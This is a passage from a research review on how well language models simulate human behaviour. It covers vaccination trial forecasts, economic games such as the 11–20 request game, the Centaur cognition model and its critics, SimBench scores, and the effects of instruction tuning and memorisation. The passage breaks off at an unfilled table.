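*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations against behavior that official records could confirm. It used two field trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised the share of people who got a first dose by 4.7 percentage points, and four other treatments made little difference. In rural Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points and a larger one by 11.2. A health message there was followed by a fall of 3.2 points, which could easily be chance. These figures come from the 60% of participants the researchers held back for testing.

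The models predicted each participant's probability of vaccination from their profile and assigned treatment. Without data from the trials, they did badly, and some missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. Batistoni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, and these models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment. One model without extra training came close to the real Swedish effects, but only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every group, and therefore no effect from any treatment.

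GPT-4o seemed to do much better, with an estimate of 4.2 points for the payment, but it may have reproduced a result from its training data. The trial was published before GPT-4o was trained, and the paper reports the same 4.2 points. The figure among the participants kept back for testing was 4.7 points.

The researchers also fine-tuned the four open models on a *pilot* made up of a fifth of each trial's participants or villages. The predicted vaccination rates then looked realistic. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square) in the predicted effects, in percentage points.

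| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own results, without a model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance in the human results can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

All the forecasts fall within the range expected by chance, so these trials can't show whether the models learned anything about the interventions. The models appear to have learned mostly chance patterns in the pilot data. In Sweden, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana, the models tied the pilot's results to the names of particular villages and carried little over to other villages.

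The models trained on the Swedish pilot were moderately good at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire included questions about attitudes to vaccines. A simple regression on four of those questions did just as well. This accuracy did not help either of them predict the effect of the payment. A treatment effect of 5 points changes the usual measure of error in individual predictions by only about 0.002, so a model that leaves out the treatment scores almost as well as one that includes it.

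### Which results conflict?

The correlation of 0.85 in the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues is between predicted and real effects, while the 0.10 that Li and Ji found is between errors in the predicted effects and errors in the simulated answers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Li and Ji's correlation would be low even if every predicted effect were nearly right, as long as the small remaining errors were unrelated to how realistic the answers were.

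Zhu and colleagues, like Li and Ji, observe that a simulation can be better at reproducing people's answers than at predicting the effects of an intervention, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues are hopeful because a simulation that misrepresents public opinion may still predict the direction of an effect, while Li and Ji warn that one that represents opinion well may not. Both inferences are sound. The poor results of simulated polls don't settle whether models can predict effects, and a vendor whose simulation matches a poll has not shown that its simulated customers will respond to an advertisement as real ones would.

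GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, while Astra's direct forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. Either the method or the model could explain the difference. A model making direct forecasts can take account of the disappointing results of earlier trials, but Astra is also several generations newer than GPT-4. A fair comparison would have one recent model use both methods on the same unpublished trials.

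Studies disagree most about behavior outside surveys. Vivalt found that models' direct forecasts were more accurate than predicting no effect across many economics trials, but Batistoni and colleagues could not show that simulations did better than the same baseline in two vaccination trials. The vaccination trials provided only eight noisy effects, too few to detect a modest advantage, so they don't refute Vivalt's result. They do show that average accuracy over many trials guarantees little about the next one. A health service with a single message to test would have good reason to ask a recent model for a forecast with a range, and to run the trial anyway if the range included both a useful effect and no effect.

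## Do models behave like people in economic decisions?

For many economic decisions, researchers can compare what a model does with what real people do and with what a perfectly rational and selfish person would do. The last two often differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept a single token, so a selfish proposer would offer only one. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically offer 40 to 50. Even in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject the offer, they give away 20 to 30. Language models have sometimes been more selfish than people and sometimes more generous.

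### Early experiments

Economists call their imaginary rational person *Homo economicus*. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed a language-model counterpart, *Homo silicus*. A researcher gives a model money, information and preferences in a prompt, then observes its decisions. The paper's first draft used GPT-3, and the current version revisits five published studies with newer models.

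A 1986 study asked people whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% called it unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with personas ranging from socialist to libertarian. The left-leaning personas always called the increase unfair, the right-leaning ones were more tolerant, and larger increases generally got worse ratings. These patterns held when the researchers translated the question or replaced the shovels with other goods. But for about half the combinations of price and political view, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times, an extreme case of under-dispersion. The original study also didn't report its participants' politics, so the differences between personas can't be checked against its human answers.

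The other results mostly went in the same direction as the human ones. When a minimum wage rose, simulated employers hired workers with more experience, as real employers had done in a field experiment. However, results varied widely between models. People tend to favor whichever option they are told is the status quo, and some models showed this bias strongly while others barely did. In dictator games, when models weren't told what preferences to have, some maximized the players' total payoff and others chose selfishly.

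Horton and two colleagues treat such simulations as a form of economic theory, useful for finding ideas that researchers must then test on people. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs these simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reran four classic experiments with simulated participants identified only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson". The larger models reproduced the main findings on the ultimatum game, sentences that are easy to misread, and obedience to an authority who orders electric shocks. The fourth experiment tested the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth. The newer models' answers were too accurate to resemble human guesses, with most simulated participants giving the exact melting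 point of aluminum, 660°C.

Aher and colleagues call this *hyper-accuracy distortion* and suspect it comes from training models to be truthful, since earlier GPT models did not show it. The Columbia digital twins later had the same problem with factual questions. The distortion matters for economics because people often trade, or fail to agree on a price, because they know different things. A simulated used-car market in which every buyer can spot a bad engine would leave out the main reason buyers distrust sellers.

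### The 11–20 money request game

In this game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, which guarantees the most money. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each lower request takes one more step of reasoning about the other player. Economists call this *level-k* reasoning.

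Game theory predicts a mixture of requests. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so every request that players use must earn the same on average. Asking for k shekels earns:

k + 20 × (probability that the other player asks for k + 1)

Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns the same on average only if the other player asks for 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. Repeating the calculation for lower requests gives the full equilibrium.

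| Request | Steps of reasoning | Share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% |

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each and compared their requests with those of 108 people in the original experiment. People typically asked for 17. Most of the models asked for 19 or 20, which takes two or three fewer steps of reasoning. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose requests were spread even more widely than people's.

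Someone who used these models to prepare for a game against real people would choose badly. The best reply to a player who asks for 19 shekels is to ask for 18. But against a player who asks for 17, asking for 18 earns no bonus, so it brings in only 18 shekels, while the best reply, 16, earns 36.

The models' mistakes had several causes. Some explanations misstated the rules, for example by saying that the bonus goes to the player who asks for one shekel more. Explanations from Claude 3 Opus described high requests as fair to the opponent. GPT-4's explanation for choosing 19 was a dislike of losses, yet it chose the same number in a version of the game where that reason did not apply. Neither adding the demographic traits of 143 Americans to the prompts nor telling the models to reason step by step made the answers more human. When Gao and colleagues included examples of answers, the models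 mostly repeated them. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original players' choices and reasons produced a distribution that was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, and this is only weak evidence of how it would play a new game.

Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the better-known beauty contest game, where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Memorization may explain the contrast. When asked to write out the rules of each game, the models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest but almost never for the 11–20 game. But these results date from early 2024, and current models are much less likely to misunderstand such simple rules.

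### A model trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on many human decisions instead of looking for a better prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this to create Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including each participant's instructions, choices and feedback. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of the choices come from "bandit" tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

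Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Binz and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of its size. They trained these only to predict the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

They then compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialized psychological models. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice. The table converts these scores into typical probabilities, using e^(−score).

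| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better when the researchers changed the task. Its lead was largest in the test with three slot machines, partly because the specialized model was barely better than guessing at random among the three. On logical reasoning, which was not in the training data, Centaur beat Llama but still assigned a low probability to people's actual answers.

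Binz and colleagues also report good results on economic games that were not in the training data. But when Gao and colleagues tested the version of Centaur released in 2024, its requests in the 11–20 game were varied but did not match people's. The 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, lists economic games among the subjects that the model's training data still needed to cover.

### The dispute over Centaur

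Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but dispute what this implies. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested it on tasks that expose the limits of the human mind. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (Kritik Bakis, 2025), a reprint of a *Science* news story, reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur could also be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model with realistic limits might explain nothing, because predicting behavior is not the same as explaining it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a model of behavior without cognition.

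Xie and Zhu raised a different concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which is that a model could predict people's choices from patterns, such as repeating the last choice, while ignoring the task. Liu and Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by deleting the instructions from four experiments or replacing them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. When only the list of past choices remained, it outperformed them in two of the four experiments. Its predictions were better with the original text, however, so it was also using some of the other information.

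A broader test counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only the record of past choices. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain the models' success. But their skill did not transfer reliably to new experiments. All 14 beat the best untrained model on experiments from Psych-101, but only three did so on a set of new ones.

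*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) makes the most serious criticism of Centaur for anyone who wants to simulate an economy. Centaur's main scores measure how well it predicts a person's next choice from that person's real choices so far, but in a simulation it has only its own earlier choices as a history. Suppose someone picks the left slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it starts with the left machine and runs on its own, it picks that machine forever.

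Namazova and colleagues found a similar failure in Centaur. In a task where the better of two machines changed halfway through, Centaur predicted the next choice well on test data generated by a standard learning model. When it made the choices itself, some runs never switched machines and others seemed to switch at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but adapted better to the change.

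The two teams disagree about a second task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, running alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining turns as people do. They measured how often it chose the better machine on each turn, which can reveal differences that average earnings hide. This difference in measures doesn't fully explain the conflicting results on exploration.

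Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions about the criticism. In the *Science* story, Binz defended the model as a tool for trying out experiments before running them on people and for developing theories. The second use doesn't require Centaur to work like a human mind, and the team had already given an example of it. In an experiment where people chose between products rated by four experts, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not. These choices led them to a revised theory that fitted the data as well as Centaur and was easy to interpret.

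*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply. It describes Centaur as a "black box" and says that fitting people's choices is necessary but not sufficient. It proposes an alternative model, CORE, which combines established ideas about memory and learning and has about 100,000 times fewer parameters. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, but Centaur was developed on an older collection of experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

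Binz and Schulz also ran CORE on its own, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for. It reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 on exploration and 9 of 13 on risk and delayed rewards. It did worst on language and social judgment, where it reproduced 7 of 12, probably because it had learned only from experiments and lacked general knowledge. It missed an effect familiar to marketers, in which adding an inferior third product can make buyers care more about quality and less about price.

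### From single choices to markets

In a market, each decision changes the situation that others face. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade a risky asset whose underlying value the traders knew. People given the same task often bid the price far above that value until it crashes. The models produced only weak bubbles, with prices close to the underlying value, and their trading strategies varied less than people's. A regulator who tested a rule against bubbles in such a simulated market might wrongly conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

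One reason for the difference may be that traders who know an asset's value will pay more than that only if they expect to resell it for even more. They can reasonably expect this when many of the other traders are confused, bored or overconfident people, but not when the traders are nearly identical and all price the asset correctly.

Small errors about individuals can also grow through feedback. Suppose an asset is worth $100, its price is $110, and the next price equals the average of what traders expect. Real traders expect the $10 gap to grow by 5%, while simulated ones expect it to shrink by 5%. Their forecasts are $110.50 and $109.50, a difference of less than 1% that few surveys would detect. After n rounds, the gap is:

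gap = 10 × 1.05ⁿ for the real traders, and 10 × 0.95ⁿ for the simulated ones

After 20 rounds, the real price is about $126.50 and still rising, while the simulated price is about $103.60 and falling toward $100. As with simulated polls, adding more simulated people would not correct this error.

An error about even one person can change a simulation's outcome. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a bank has 100 depositors. The first withdraws her money whatever happens, the second withdraws once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on until everyone has withdrawn. Suppose a simulation gets 99 of them exactly right but has the second depositor wait for two withdrawals instead of one. The average number of withdrawals that depositors wait for rises by only 0.01, but in the simulation nobody follows the first depositor and the bank survives.

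Bargaining can be just as sensitive. Suppose 95% of real people accept an offer of 45 tokens out of 100, and 70% accept 30. A proposer then earns more on average by offering 45 (0.95 × 55 = 52.3 tokens) than by offering 30 (0.70 × 70 = 49). If 80% of simulated responders accept 30 tokens, the lower offer appears to earn 56 tokens and so looks better. A company that followed the simulation would lose only about three tokens per negotiation, but 30% of its deals would fail instead of 5%. Simulated responders can show the right general pattern, as they did in Aher and colleagues' study, and still be too inaccurate for choosing an offer.

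### Reasoning models and economic theory

Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, which should help them avoid simple mistakes that people make. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on 144 games, each with two players and two options. People followed game theory less often in more complex games, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was about the same for one group of models (−0.40 to −0.42), but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI that played close to the theory throughout. GPT-OSS therefore played better than those models but simulated people less realistically in complex games, where people depart furthest from the theory.

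*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found a similar divide in a game where cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. Models without extended reasoning often failed to cooperate and reacted to the other player's reputation and emotions, which should not have mattered. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, cooperated in every round. GPT-5.2 still cooperated every time at its minimum reasoning effort, although its explanations were sometimes less confident.

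Models do not move toward the theoretical prediction in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), three larger open models cooperated every time when they answered directly, while a small one betrayed its partner in almost every round. Neither pattern resembles a human population, in which some people cooperate and others don't. When the larger models reasoned privately first, their play varied widely from one run to the next. A researcher could therefore make a simulated society look much more or less trusting by changing whether the models reason before they answer.

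There is some reason to expect reasoning models to keep moving closer to game theory's predictions when they play repeatedly. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents which learn to predict their opponents and respond well to those predictions will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Reasoning models that did this would be worse stand-ins for people, who often don't reach equilibrium.

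But playing a game is different from predicting how people will play it. In most of these experiments, models made the decisions themselves, and a model that plays perfectly might still forecast people's mistakes if asked to. Someone planning against human opponents needs that forecast. For example, a player who knows that people usually ask for 17 shekels can ask for 16.

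## Why do the errors arise, and do better models remove them?

Whether future models will simulate people more accurately depends on what causes current models' errors. A larger model can learn more from the same text, but not information that was never written down. If instruction tuning causes the errors, a larger model given the same tuning may still make them.

### A common scale

Studies of one model and one survey can't separate these causes. SimBench, the collection of 20 datasets that Hu and colleagues built, puts 45 models on the same scale. Its questions include opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and jokes that people rated, and its participants come from more than 130 countries. Each model predicts how a described group answered, and its score is:

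score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from humans / distance of a uniform guess from humans)

The distance is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the earlier example, the real answers were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the simulated ones were 70%, 25% and 5%. The simulation is 20 points from the real answers and a uniform guess is 16.7 points from them, so the score is 100 × (1 − 20 / 16.7), or about −20. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly on a question.

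The best average score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. Most models averaged below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores varied widely between tasks, from 67 on a set of American opinion questions to 6 on choices between gambles, −19 on how funny people found jokes and −38 on a large set of moral dilemmas.

### What the training text leaves out

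One suspected cause is that the training text contains far more about some people than others. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, using World Values Survey data from 17 countries and territories. They counted how often a sample of web training text named each place's ten largest cities, then checked whether models that scored better on general benchmarks also simulated that place's people more accurately. General ability explained 60% of the differences in accuracy between models for Canada, but only 6% for Pakistan. The link between general ability and accuracy tended to be stronger for places whose cities were named more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

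A generally better model simulates Canadians better but Pakistanis hardly any better. This is what we would expect if the training text contained too little about Pakistan, but the evidence is indirect, because places that are rare in English web text also differ from Canada in many other ways.

The newest models show the same weakness. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of 16 models on older surveys, was worth 23 people overall, but only 13 to 17 on the African and Latin American surveys and a collection of global opinion questions.

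### Training for one good answer

Instruction tuning may explain why simulated Americans agree with one another too much. Americans constantly write about their disagreements, so the cause isn't missing text. Before instruction tuning, a model is penalized in training whenever it gives a low probability to something a person wrote, so it has to give some probability to every common opinion. Instruction tuning rewards answers that raters like. If raters slightly prefer one answer, a model gets the most reward by giving that answer nearly every time. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) also blame this training, which they say favors helpful and socially desirable answers over those of minorities.

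Hu and colleagues compared 13 raw models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people are spread evenly over the options. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and beyond an entropy of about 0.8, tuning made the simulation worse. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94, but it is this strong partly because it was calculated from averages over many questions.

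For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Opinion on many political disputes is more evenly divided than that, so tuning reduces accuracy most on the questions where a poll would be most informative.

On average, tuning still helps. Hu and colleagues estimate that narrowing the range of answers lowered scores by 1.7 points, while tuning's other effects raised them by 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better. However, they asked only the tuned models to state percentages, so some of the difference may come from how they asked.

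Centaur, the model trained on human choices, shows that training doesn't have to narrow the answers. The raw Llama model it is based on scored 1.2 on SimBench. Ordinary instruction tuning raised that to 16.6, mostly through gains on questions where people agree. Centaur scored only 8.5, but it improved on the raw model by preserving the variety of answers.

Tuned models seem to retain much of what they learned about disagreement. When Chen and colleagues asked models for a single answer per simulated person, the distributions for American questions were 0.056 to 0.090 away from the human ones, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. When they asked for the whole distribution of answers, the distance fell to between 0.011 and 0.023.

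Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found a similar contradiction within a single model. He described four situations to Qwen, a Chinese open model, and had 40 personas based on real Turkish survey respondents choose how to react. On average, 69% of them picked the most popular option. When he asked the same model how the whole population would react, it gave the most popular option only 36%. The personas agreed most when one option looked like the sensible choice. Özkan had no answers from real people to these four questions, so the experiment shows that the two methods disagree but not which one is right.

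On real Turkish survey questions, asking three models for the whole distribution of answers brought them 7 to 10 points closer to the human answers. But it overcorrected the spread, raising the standard deviation from about half the human value to between 1.26 and 1.37 times the human value. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reduce under-dispersion. According to Özkan, this is because the missing variation is between personas, and temperature only varies each persona's answers.

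### Remembered results

Some apparent successes come from memory. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a random sample of 345 people, compared with 13 to 79 people on each of six other survey programs. On an evenly split question, the typical error would be 2.7 percentage points for the General Social Survey and 5.6 to 13.9 points for the others. This supports the suspicion that models have memorized many of this old survey's published results.

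Hu and colleagues argue that memorization explains little of how well models score on SimBench. Most of its data is in specialized statistical files that web crawlers can't easily read, and even on the widely used American opinion questions, no model scored close to 100. Their argument is plausible, but SimBench leaves out the General Social Survey for licensing reasons, and the signs of memorization are clearest in that survey.

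*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* provides better evidence by testing 16 models on 250 poll questions asked in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The models ranked almost the same as they had on the older surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Their scores were higher because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe. So memory inflates some results but doesn't explain the models' general ability.

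Özkan asked Qwen to predict a past Turkish election from voters' values, without naming the parties they supported. Its estimate for the whole country had a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. But when the model answered as one voter at a time, the largest party received 88% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election, so the accurate national estimate was almost certainly a memory of the result.

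He also tested a common argument against memorization, which is that a model must be reasoning if its answer changes when a relevant fact changes. A relevant change moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. A changed answer may therefore show only that the model reacts to any new text.

Models can still do more than repeat memorized results. They predicted ten of a person's attitudes more accurately, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, when given a persona that included five of that person's other stated values than when given a demographic persona. The gain is small, but a memorized national result could not have produced it.

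### Stereotypes from persona prompts

When a model gives a simulated Republican's view on immigration, it may infer that view from everything in the persona, recall polls of Republicans, or fall back on a stereotype. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tried to determine which of these explains the models' answers. They had models answer 30 policy questions in the role of more than 17,000 participants in a 2021 American election survey, then measured how strongly each trait predicted the real and the simulated opinions. The paper's summary gives the number of models as 18, but its tables list about 30.

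Party dominated the simulated answers on every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models used the other traits accurately. Shor and colleagues conclude that the answers come mainly from stereotypes about what each party's supporters think. The test can't rule out that the models were recalling the survey from training, though, because the researchers deliberately chose one that predates the models' training cutoffs.

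Shor and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, show how such errors cancel out. The average error in support for a policy was 10 points for the whole sample, but 18 among Democrats and 30 among Republicans. The researchers also say that accuracy falls sharply for rare combinations such as Black Republicans, though their own numbers are mixed. The average error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly less than for all Republicans, but the model identified the majority view on only half the issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans.

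SimBench also suggests that models do worse at simulating groups defined by traits with a strong public image. On the same questions, scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious the group was, by 5.0 when it specified the group's politics, and by only 1.2 when it specified gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably larger than usual.

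Adding detail to a persona can make the stereotyping worse. In Özkan's survey test, giving each persona a backstory made the answers 10 to 11 points less accurate and reduced their standard deviation to 0.20 to 0.37 times that of human answers. He suspects that telling a model to play a character makes it exaggerate the role.

### Wording and order

In the same draft, Shor and colleagues found that the order of facts in a persona can move a topline by ten points or more. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On every question, the gap between the highest and lowest result was between 6 and 20 points. These are extremes out of 100 attempts, and a typical order produced a result 1 to 4 points from the average. But a researcher who tries only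 one order cannot tell whether it is typical.

The order and labels of the answers also affect a model's choice. Early models tended to pick the option labelled "A". When researchers shuffled the options to remove this bias, the models' answers were close to random. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that models also react to changes in wording that don't affect people, yet lack some human biases, such as the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A company that tests a questionnaire on a model could therefore fix wording that wouldn't confuse people and miss wording that would.

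This problem may be shrinking. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, rewording the request changed the accuracy of recent models only slightly. But that study mostly asked for percentages directly, and nobody seems to have repeated the persona-order test on a model from late 2026.

### Do newer and larger models do better?

On SimBench, larger models usually did better. The tuned Llama 3.1 models scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. That is roughly 16 to 18 points for every tenfold increase in size, so further gains quickly become expensive. Longer reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the answers too rational. Verasight did gain from step-by-step reasoning, but it was simulating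 one person at a time.

There appear to be no published SimBench scores for models from 2026. In November, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still cited 40.8 as the best score. Evidence on whether progress has continued therefore has to come from other tests, and the answer depends on what the model is simulating.

**Toplines** have improved the most. On the 250 new poll questions, the weakest model was as accurate as a random sample of 7 people, and the best was as accurate as a sample of 49. For an evenly split question, those samples have typical errors of about 19 and 7 points. The models differ in size and price as well as age, so the improvement may not all come from newer generations. A rough calculation also suggests progress since SimBench. On older surveys, a uniform guess is as accurate as a sample of 4 people and Claude Fable 5.2 is as accurate as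 a sample of 23, so the model's typical error is about 42% of the guess's. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 51% on the part of SimBench that uses large surveys, although that part covers groups and uses a different measure of distance.

Ziems and colleagues expect models to keep getting better at predicting overall survey results. They tested 85 small models trained with different amounts of computation, and the error on survey questions fell steadily as computation increased. By extrapolating, they estimate that 83 times as much computation would bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This assumes the same trend continues until the error is nearly gone, which seems optimistic for a country with so little training text.

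The leading models still share many errors, as they did in Verasight's tests. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. So agreement between two top models is poor evidence that either is right.

A model that is more accurate for the whole sample may not be more accurate for groups within it. In tests by Shor and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, had the same median error for the whole sample, 6.7 points. But the error rose from 12 points to 20 among Democrats and from 25 to 33 among Republicans. These are small, cheap models, so the result doesn't show that the most capable models have also got worse.

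Newer models have improved slowly or not at all at simulating individuals and reproducing the spread of answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a personality questionnaire and on economic games that thousands of people had played. The table compares older and newer models in two series.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
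|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted correctly from demographics | 29.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| Answers predicted correctly from the person's other answers | 46.4% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Average error in a player's next move, from 0 to 100 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Distance between simulated and real distributions of moves | 6.9 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
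| Simulated SD divided by human SD | 0.62 | – | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The newer models predicted a few more questionnaire answers correctly. OpenAI's became worse at predicting moves in games, and the distance between their simulated distribution of moves and the real one more than doubled. Under-dispersion did not improve in either series. This fits the theory that instruction tuning causes it, since every new assistant still goes through that training. Centaur, an older model, had a ratio of 0.93.

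Newer models are also little better at simulating people's attitudes to computer security and privacy. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gave 12 models 30 tests. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 61. The GPT-5 models beat the GPT-4.1 family by less than three points on average, and extended reasoning didn't help.

Scale alone may never be enough for models to simulate some behavior accurately. Ziems and colleagues expect it to bring no improvement on at least a third of the psychological tasks they tested, including some on risk aversion and on applying what one has learned to related problems. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on human data for five of the hardest tasks, and on four of them the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Predictions of how the same person would answer years later did improve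 with scale, but gaining five percentage points of accuracy would take over 1,000 times as much computation. All of these were base models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the best current assistants might not follow the same pattern.

Newer models have become good at forecasting **treatment effects** directly, as Vivalt found, but simulated experiments still exaggerate them. When Ye and colleagues had leading models simulate the participants in eight experiments, the models' estimates of 25 effects were off by an average of 1.25 to 3.9 SDs, depending on the model. Most real effects are well below 1 SD. Under-dispersion inflates simulated effects measured in SDs but doesn't affect direct forecasts.

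## Can human data correct a simulation?

Newer models repeat many of the old errors, so researchers also try to correct simulations with real people's answers. One method is to fine-tune the model on those answers. Another, called *rectification*, leaves the model unchanged and uses a small human sample to correct the final estimate.

### Fine-tuning on past experiments

SocSci210 is a training set of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 survey experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built it from a public archive of studies on nationally representative samples (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). Each record contains a participant's demographic traits, the text they read, the question and their answer.

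They fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their main score is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the real distribution, with every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the answers | Distance from the real distribution | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
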